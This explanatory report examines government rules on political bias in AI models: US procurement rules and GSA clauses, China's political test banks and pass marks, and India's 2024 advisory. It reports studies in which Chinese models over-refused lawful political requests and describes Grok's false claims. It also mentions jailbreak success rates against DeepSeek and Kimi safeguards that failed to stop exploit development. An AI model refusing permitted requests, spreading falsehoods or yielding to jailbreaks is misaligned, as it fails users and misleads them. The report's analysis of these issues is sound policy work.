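The neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them.

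That exception lets a model write a partisan speech on request, and it lets a developer build in a political judgment if the developer discloses it. The order told the White House budget office to let vendors be transparent about such judgments by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results. The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further, since a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it.

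The order's description of DEI is much broader. It covers the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, which officials can check against evidence. It also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, while the order names no dogma of the political right. Scholars disagree about how much these concepts explain, so a model takes a position whether it uses systemic racism to explain a gap in incomes or dismisses the idea.

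### The case for the rule

Defenders of the rule can argue that officials should not rely on tools with hidden political judgments. Suppose an agency uses a model to summarize thousands of public comments on a proposed regulation, and its developer has trained it to favor one side's comments. The official who reads the summaries would have no way to notice, and neither would the people who wrote the comments. Civil servants have to keep party politics out of such work, and it would be strange to hold their software to a lower standard.

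*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that more than three million military and civilian staff have access to GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that offers language models. This strengthens the argument, because a hidden choice by one developer could influence a great many of them at once. The government is also a customer, and customers routinely specify what they want.

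Even the rule's critics accept much of this. Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy has campaigned against one of the government's vendors, calls the principles "great principles to aim for". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she agreed the government should evaluate models for bias. The dispute is mostly about who decides what counts as bias, and on what evidence.

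The defenders' argument best supports disclosure, because a buyer who knows about a slant can correct for it or choose another product. It gives much less support to a ban on particular ideas, which would replace the developer's political judgment with the administration's.

### What vendors must hand over

Vought issued the memorandum, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, about three weeks after the order's deadline. It repeats the order's neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order.

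An agency that wants to buy a language model must now ask the vendor for four things. The first is the acceptable use policy, which sets out how customers may use the product. The second is a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests. The other two are user guides or tutorials, and a channel for feedback about outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

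Large developers already publish most of this material, and the memorandum sets no minimum level of detail. Hickok warns that the cards could become a bureaucratic exercise with generic answers, and cites xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The company released Grok 4 without a card. In a later card, it acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it was doing to reduce it, and the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

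An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for instance because the public will talk to the model directly. It can request:

- the system prompt, particularly any instructions for questions on which reliable information is incomplete or open to interpretation;
- the types of output that the developer's filters restrict;
- the vendor's own bias tests and its methods, such as paired prompts on political topics;
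- any training that took place outside the United States;
- any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one.

The last two items would reveal whether a developer had adjusted a model to satisfy a foreign censor. Read literally, the final item also covers changes made to comply with a U.S. state law, such as Colorado's statute on algorithmic discrimination. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

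The memorandum requires an agency to obtain "sufficient information" to decide whether a model complies. It sets no score that a model must reach and does not require the agency to do any testing itself, and all of the information can come from the vendor. Hickok considers this a conflict of interest and points out that the budget office's April 2025 general memorandum on buying AI does require independent evaluation.

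Hickok also objects that complaints about a model's answers go to the vendor instead of the government. This is only partly right, because agencies must set up their own process for employees to report violations. But nobody has to count or publish the reports, so the public will not learn how many complaints a model draws each year.

Under the memorandum, agencies should label the relevant contract terms as material to eligibility and payment, to support termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, a vendor whose contract is terminated for this reason must pay the cost of removing the model if it first had a reasonable period to fix the problem. Although this use is not in the memorandum, the label could also support a fraud suit under the False Claims Act, which carries triple damages, against a vendor that knowingly misstates its compliance.

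The requirements applied at once to new purchases. Agencies should add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and must do so before using an option to extend a contract. Hickok calls this a massive loophole, since most leading developers already had contracts. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise. The order has no end date, so if the memorandum expires, agencies would still have the same duty but no instructions for carrying it out.

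### Three versions of a contract clause

Vought's memorandum sets out what agencies' contracts must achieve but mostly leaves the wording to the agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that much of the government buys through, has written three versions of that wording. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026.

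That draft gave the government the right to run automated tests on a vendor's system at any time, using its own benchmarks. The tests could look for bias, untruthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. GSA did not have to disclose the questions or the scoring. A vendor could therefore lose a contract over a test it had never seen, for favoring a dogma that the clause defined only by one example, "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

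The draft was also harsher than the order it carried out. It gave vendors no time to fix a violation before termination. It banned encoding partisan judgments but left out the order's exception for judgments that a user requests or can see, the part of the rule that its defenders can most easily justify. It also gave the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbade the system to refuse a task because of the vendor's own policies. Anthropic had just fallen out with the Pentagon over a very similar demand.

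After complaints from industry, GSA published a revision on June 17. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the changes that favor vendors. GSA removed the reference to DEI and the demand for a license covering any lawful purpose. A vendor would owe removal costs only if it had received specific written notice and then failed to fix the problem. The government would also have to disclose enough, in confidence, for the vendor to understand the decision.

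The June draft was stricter in one respect. The March draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that a system followed the principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). No developer can guarantee every answer a language model gives, and many federal contractors only resell or build on models that other companies trained.

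More than 75 comments arrived over the summer. A contractors' coalition wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software trade group BSA said implementing the principles was infeasible. These companies have a commercial interest in lighter duties, but civil liberties groups, which have no such interest, also wanted the principles removed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its partners warned that undefined principles and government benchmarks together created opportunities for "political weaponization".

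GSA issued the current version at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Officials could use the clause immediately, before it took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this version removes the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most references to the principles. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

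| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Clause in force since October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" the principles | "Ensure" the principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological dogmas | Banned, with DEI as the example | Banned, with no example | No express ban |
| Government tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose them | At any time, with disclosure if the government cites bias to justify a penalty | Right to test kept, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
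| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" and told Will that it reflected how unworkable the requirement was. But a vendor must still hand over, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, which the clause no longer lists. McSherry worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could come to mean whatever officials decide to call ideological. The word "unsolicited" does at least protect answers that a user asked for, and the remaining duty is mostly about accuracy. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official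 could still use that duty to "force the hand of a vendor", though with less room than before.

GSA cannot repeal the president's order, which still requires every new contract for a language model to include both principles. An agency that relies on the October clause alone may not comply with the order, and a stricter agency could restore the neutrality duty in its own contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalog of standing contracts, on November 6, and that a formal rulemaking is to follow. The clause may therefore change again.

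### Enforcement and the complaint about Grok

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking and accurate were "pretty harsh". According to Hickok, the administration had imposed none by late March 2026. The deadline for agencies to update their procedures had passed only two weeks earlier, so the lack of penalties proves little by itself. The government's response to a specific complaint is better evidence.

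On August 28, 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) and its allies asked Vought to block federal use of Grok. They argued that Grok's ideological bias, erratic behavior and tolerance for hate speech made it incompatible with the order. More than 30 groups signed, and Axios (2025) pointed out that most of them oppose much of what Trump does. They were using his rule against a company owned by Elon Musk, a major donor to his campaign. Whatever their motive, the complaint had some basis, because Grok had claimed that South Africa was committing a "white genocide" and had cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

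The following month, GSA signed an 18-month agreement that made Grok available to every federal agency for 42 cents each. The groups wrote again on October 29, and Public Citizen argued in that letter that Kratsios's testimony amounted to admitting that Grok's reported behavior contradicted the order. Their third letter, in February 2026, added sexually exploitative images to the list (Public Citizen, 2026). According to a news story that MEXC republished, Public Citizen said the budget office had not answered either of the first two letters. Grok's use in government meanwhile expanded, including to GenAI.mil.

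xAI would have had a defense. It blamed the "white genocide" answers on an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, and the order forbids only judgments that a developer encodes intentionally. The truth-seeking principle has no such limit, and false claims about the Holocaust are about as clear a violation as one could find. But the notorious answers came from the public chatbot on X, and agencies may use a version with different instructions. Officials could have tested the government's version and published the result. If they did test it, they have not told the public.

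The groups cannot force an answer because the order gives no one a right to enforce it against the government in court. Officials can therefore ignore a well-documented complaint about a vendor they favor and act on a weak one about a vendor they dislike. Their silence over Grok does not prove favoritism, since they would also be silent if they never enforced the rule against anyone.

### How the rule can fail both ways

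On paper, the neutrality principle is ideological review, because a developer can lose a contract over its model's political judgments. The original wording is also one-sided, because it describes DEI at length and gives no comparable example. The memorandum and the October clause are more even-handed. But even with the example removed, the officials who decide what counts as dogma work for the president who named DEI as one.

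In practice the rule has so far looked more like compliance theater. The term fits a little loosely, since political slant is not a safety hazard in the way that hacking is, but the rule still has a risk to reduce, which is that officials will rely on slanted answers. A vendor can meet the minimum requirements by sending documents it wrote for other purposes and giving the agency an email address, without changing its model or measuring the model's bias. An agency that asks for nothing more will have complete paperwork but won't know whether the model is neutral. The optional requests are better because a paired-prompt test could reveal bias. An agency that asked for the test results, repeated some of the tests and refused a model that failed would be doing real review.

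The two failures can also reinforce each other. If nobody checks compliance in ordinary years, most vendors will probably be in breach of some reading of "neutral". An official who wants to punish one of them can then just start checking. The government need not reveal its tests in advance and can suspend use at any time, so the punishment could look like routine quality control. Nothing on the public record indicates that this has happened. The most severe action against an AI vendor, the supply-chain designation of Anthropic, was taken under other laws.

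Vendors may also adjust their models before anyone asks them to. The financial penalty is now small, since a 25% cap on a 42-cent purchase comes to about ten cents, but losing the government as a customer would cost far more. A developer that cannot see the test therefore has reason to avoid any answer that might annoy whoever set it. If that developer trains one main model for all its customers, the public could get the same cautious answers, even though the order disclaims any such aim.

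### What a government may demand as a buyer

The First Amendment would almost certainly prevent Congress from requiring every chatbot in the country to avoid "ideological dogmas". The government has more freedom when it spends its own money, and two Supreme Court decisions roughly define how much.

After a dispute over federal grants for photographs that many people found obscene or blasphemous, Congress told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for the public's diverse beliefs when it judged applications. Karen Finley and three other performance artists sued, and in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) the Supreme Court upheld the provision eight to one. The majority read it as one consideration among many, not a ban on any kind of art, and reasoned that vague criteria do less constitutional harm when the government acts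 as a patron than when it regulates. But the justices warned that they would face a different case if the endowment used subjective criteria to penalize disfavored viewpoints.

*Finley* helps the government because it suggests that a term like "neutral" is not unconstitutional just because it is vague, and that officials may use criteria in spending that they could not impose by law. A purchase is arguably an easier case than a grant, since the agency will use the product for its own work. An agency that puts a chatbot on its website to explain tax rules, for example, is entitled to decide what the chatbot tells people. However, the order is stricter than the provision in *Finley* because it makes neutrality a condition of buying a model rather than one factor to weigh against price and quality. If agencies in practice rejected models only for left-wing answers, they would come close to the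 penalty on viewpoints that the Court warned about.

The other decision, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), dealt with conditions that reach beyond the funded work. Congress had offered money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad only to organizations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished terms that define what the government is paying for from terms that use the money to control speech outside the program. An organization that had to adopt the government's view could not set that view aside when it spent private money.

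For AI, the distinction depends on which version of a model officials judge. A requirement about the system prompt for government users defines the product the government is buying, and the vendor can leave other customers' versions unchanged. Demands about training are more doubtful, because retraining a separate model for one customer is expensive and the developer may have to change the model everyone uses. The order makes such demands more likely by referring to how models are "developed". GSA was more careful on this point than the other terms of its March draft would suggest, since the draft provided for tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users".

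The government could answer that the Alliance case concerned an organization forced to profess a belief, whereas an AI company can still publish any opinion and only its product has to be neutral. This argument is serious, and stronger if the company can cheaply supply a separate version. It would fail if an agency canceled a contract because of what the public version told ordinary users. The same limit applies to the complaint about Grok. The answers on X are good evidence that the government's version needs testing, but punishing xAI for those answers alone would raise the problem the Court identified in 2013.

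Courts have also not settled whether the Constitution protects a model's answers as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, to hold that its chatbot's output was speech. A developer has a stronger claim to protection for its own decisions about what a model should tell people, because they resemble the editorial choices that the Supreme Court treated as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Whether or not a model's answers are protected, the First Amendment limits the government's power to end a contract in retaliation for the contractor's own speech on public matters, as the Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996).

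## China's political content tests for public AI services

China is the clearest case of ideological review before release. Its rules apply to public AI services, and companies must satisfy them before launch, whereas the American purchasing rule does not formally regulate the private market. China's rules are also openly political, and a national standard turns the duty to uphold "core socialist values" into a list of risks, banks of test questions and pass marks.

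### The 2023 measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 begins with the duty to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The same clause bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, as well as terrorist content, obscenity and false information. Later clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy, much as laws elsewhere do.

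Article 17 requires a company to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization." The measures define neither term, but a chatbot open to everyone plausibly has both. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, such as blocking it.

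The final rules were milder than the April 2023 draft. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that the government dropped proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and required effective steps toward its goals instead of perfect results. Regulators can still issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other laws carry penalties too.

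### The question banks and pass marks

The measures do not explain how a company can show that its model upholds socialist values. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), published in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied a method. Companies had to assess their own service or hire an outside assessor, and submit the report when they filed. Responsible managers, including the company's legal representative, had to sign any self-assessment. A company that built on someone else's model could use only one already filed with the regulator.

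The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China later set nearly the same thresholds in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on November 1, 2025. Its drafters include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some of the companies that take the test helped write it.

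The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. A company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk, in every language the service supports, and updates it at least monthly.

| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, obscenity | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 450 |
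| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to distribute at least 870 more questions.

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company samples it, and may not use it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That phrase covers the 29 risks in the first four categories, so an archive of dissidents' essays could fail as a pornography site would. The company then filters everything it has collected. A manual check of at least 4,000 items must find at least 96% of them clean, and an automated check of a tenth of the data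 must find at least 98% clean. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week.

To test the model, staff draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank at random and judge the answers by hand. They draw another 1,000 or more for automated scoring. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions that the model must refuse and covers the 17 risks in the first two categories. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 of these questions. The other bank contains questions that the model must not refuse, about China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse at most 5% of a sample of the same size. A company therefore can't pass by training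 its model to avoid Chinese politics altogether, because the model has to discuss China's political system without harming the country's image.

The regulator also tests models itself. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a Carnegie Endowment account of specialized CAC teams that audited models with a strong focus on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC reported that companies such as 360 and DeepInsight Technology had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Neither the measures nor the standard contains the questions the CAC's teams use, so a company can't prepare just by memorizing a published list.

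### What a pass means

Suppose a company tests its model on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the question bank, and 900 of the answers are clean. The model passes with exactly 90%, although 100 answers contained at least one of the risks. If the bank is much larger than the sample, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the model's score on the whole bank is about 88.1% to 91.9%, so the company does not know whether that score is at least 90%.

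A model with a true score of 89% should fail, but it has about a 17% chance of getting 900 or more clean answers. The test instructions do not limit repeat draws, and the chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts is about 60%. The model must also pass the automated test, which makes a lucky result less likely.

Sampling error matters less than the choice of questions. The 90% is measured on questions the company wrote, so a company that writes easier questions will score higher. Two models that both score 93% may not be equally safe, and the score does not measure how likely an ordinary user is to receive a harmful answer.

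### Political and ordinary risks in one score

Three of the eight risks in the first category are plainly political: subversion, harm to the country's security, interests or image, and threats to national unity and stability. Others cover content that platforms in most countries restrict, such as terrorism and obscenity. Two are open-ended, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, so officials could use them to restrict either political content or the kind most countries restrict. The accuracy requirement also leaves some room for politics, since answers should conform to "mainstream perception" as well as scientific knowledge.

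A single 90% pass mark covers all 31 risks together, so a model can fail one of them completely and still pass. If a company includes only the minimum of 20 questions about endangering someone's physical or mental health, they make up 1% of a 2,000-question bank. A model that gave a dangerous answer to every one of them would lose about one percentage point. The three political risks need at least 150 questions, or 7.5% of the bank. A model that failed all 150 would still score about 92.5% if it passed everything else.

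The refusal test also covers the political risks, with at least 60 questions about them in a bank of 500. A model that answered all of these and refused the rest would refuse only about 88% of the sample and fail. The bank need not include any questions about endangering health, invading privacy or defaming someone, so the minimum requirements are stricter about subversion than about a user's health.

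None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking or biological weapons, which are central to safety testing in the United States and Britain. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to models that might write malware, help make chemical or biological weapons, or copy themselves, but it included no test for these abilities. The requirements in the 2025 standard omit that passage.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits. A company's public service may have extra filters that block such requests. Still, a service could meet every numerical requirement in the Chinese standard and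 be easy to misuse for hacking, so the filing could be compliance theater for that danger even if the political part of the same test works as intended.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, repeating the full set in many separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused more than 3% of the time.

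Error rates differed less consistently between Chinese and American models. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, had rates of about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

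Differences in training data or customer demand could explain some of this without any pressure from regulators. They probably don't explain all of it, because the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Switching from Chinese to English also changed a model's refusal rate by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the measures took effect, refused least. This hints that regulation played a role, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also be the reason. They do not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals.

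Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a broader range of topics from July to September 2025 and recorded refusal rates for DeepSeek of 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as the political persecution of intellectuals in China, so users who didn't ask about Chinese politics would rarely encounter them.

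*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by changing only the setting of a request. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set a third of them in China, a third in a foreign democracy and a third in invented places. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the English-language requests set in China, compared with 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in invented places. Kimi drew up a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers moved the request to China, it pointed the user toward official channels.

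The four models refused 60% of requests to organize people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They often refused even when the organizing supported the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organize. However, the models also refused 42% of requests that opposed the government without organizing anyone, which is more than that research would suggest.

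Three of the four models agreed to classify the requests, and they correctly recognized criticism as non-mobilizing 95% of the time, so the models were not simply confusing the two kinds of request. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make models refuse too much because wrongly answering a request has worse consequences for them than wrongly refusing one. The bank of questions that models must not refuse does little to correct this, since a company can fill it without including any criticism of the government.

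American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. A refusal that depends on the country therefore does not by itself prove that a government caused it.

The effect of language is harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad fell from 62 to about 20 percentage points, partly because the models deflected more often, giving vague or heavily qualified answers without openly refusing (23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English). *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese.

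Propaganda in the training data is another possible cause of slanted answers. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among these models. Both are American, so China's filing system is unlikely to have caused their slant. Some of the slant in Chinese models would probably exist without the filing system, although propaganda in the data explains outright refusals less well.

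### Open weights and training to the test

A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the effects of its training but not the filters on the developer's own service. The evidence suggests that some downloaded models still censor their answers. Liu and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which on average refused 37% of requests set in China and 22% of the rest. This is weak evidence about Chinese models because the figures average the two models together. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cites Alex Colville of the China Media Project, whose research suggested that censorship in DeepSeek's open R1 model had tightened within a few months.

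Other developers can sometimes train the censorship away. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that generated the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it generated the answer that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". In tests reported in the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, however, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance. Both findings may be right, since a developer can correct one well-known answer and miss many others.

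The standard encourages companies to train on test questions. It suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to "optimize the model" and then testing again. It does not require companies to keep that bank separate from the one used for their official score, so a high score may mean only that the model has learned those questions. *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also questions how closely companies follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

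None of these studies had access to a company's own question bank, so they could not measure how much companies train their models specifically to pass the test. The political training clearly goes beyond memorized questions, because the models refused requests the researchers wrote themselves. But CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another open-weight model, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and only 7% in English. The gap could exist because the company prepared mainly for Chinese-speaking inspectors, or because its Chinese training data came from a censored internet.

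### American tests for Communist Party narratives

American officials test the same models for signs of Chinese censorship. *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (Profit by Pakistan Today, July 2025) described a government memo on how the State and Commerce Departments were scoring Chinese models against Beijing's official positions. Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to do this testing and publish the results "as appropriate".

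CAISI released its first results on September 30, 2025. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models. The test had 190 questions, according to the news site iHLS. The percentages CAISI published for Kimi that December are more informative, because a ratio does not show how common such answers were. Each percentage is a "CCP alignment score", the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with. CAISI had expanded the question set by then, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

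Publishing such figures is not in itself ideological review. The September test was partly an accuracy check, since officials can check a claim that no detention camps existed against the evidence. The alignment score is more doubtful, because a talking point may be true or may concern a question on which reasonable people disagree. The score also covers only one government's positions, so a model would not lose points for repeating Washington's.

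Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the September results as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department was therefore both running the test and promoting the competing products. Refusing to buy a model because of its alignment score would be ideological review, but easier to defend than most, since a buyer has good reason to avoid a product that a foreign government has censored.

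Officials have also been inconsistent about publishing results. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In August 2026 Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had left findings on propaganda and censorship out of its latest evaluations, and asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test for them again. If officials publish such scores only when it suits them, readers will have trouble telling a change in the models from a change in policy.

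### India's permission requirement of March 2024

India briefly demanded official permission for some AI models, but it had no testing system like China's. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code.

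On March 1, about a week later, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested, and to label its answers as possibly wrong. With a national election due that spring, the ministry also required platforms to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. It gave them 15 days to report on what they had done.

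The advisory contained no test, pass mark or procedure for granting permission. Since every language model is unreliable to some degree, officials could have applied it to any model they chose. After entrepreneurs and investors objected, Chandrasekhar said the requirement applied to large platforms and not to startups, though the text contained no such limit. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labeling requirement.

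The timing suggests that Gemini's answer about Modi contributed to the demand, but the link is unproven because the ministry had already been pressing platforms about deepfakes for months. No company is known to have been refused permission in those two weeks. The replacement advisory kept the clause on bias and elections and still did not define bias.

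## What tests of political bias in language models measure

India's advisory doesn't prescribe a way to measure bias, and neither does the American memorandum that lets agencies request vendors' bias results. Researchers and companies have developed four main methods. They give the model a political questionnaire, send it matched requests and compare its answers, ask people of different parties to rate its answers, or have another model grade them. The methods can give different results for the same model, partly because they measure different kinds of behavior.

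### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". For each proposition, the tester offers the model four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the model on a chart with an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

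The method is easy to run, and every model gets the same questions. But *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the result depends heavily on the format. Unless told to choose, four of the ten models tested never picked an option, and even the most compliant failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. Most earlier researchers had therefore told models to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several such instructions, including a warning that the user's grandmother would die if the model didn't pick an option. Answers obtained this way are poor evidence of what a model would tell an ordinary user.

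For two of the more compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the researchers then changed only the wording of the opening question. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions, moved its score from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's chart for 2020. When the researchers dropped the fixed answers and asked for a blog post or an opinion piece, both models reversed their position on about a third of the propositions. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had produced some of the agreement.

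Both models are long obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) ran the quiz on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected their scores.

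Researchers still use and defend the quiz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used it, along with a Pew Research Center quiz, to check whether chatbots built to be more conservative were less liberal. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites earlier work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires. However, Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that such tests have calibration biases. On this evidence, a questionnaire can indicate the direction of a model's lean but not its size. Even the direction is relative to a center that depends on which propositions the quiz's designers chose and how they weighted the answers.

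### Paired prompts and the slant score

To turn a paired-prompt test into a number, the tester writes one left-wing and one right-wing request on each of a list of topics, and a grader scores each answer for quality, say from 0 to 1. A simple slant score is the mean difference between the two:

Slant = (1/n) × Σ (Lᵢ − Rᵢ)

Here n is the number of topics, and Lᵢ and Rᵢ are the scores of the answers to the left-wing and right-wing requests on topic i. A positive result means the model helped more with the left-wing requests.

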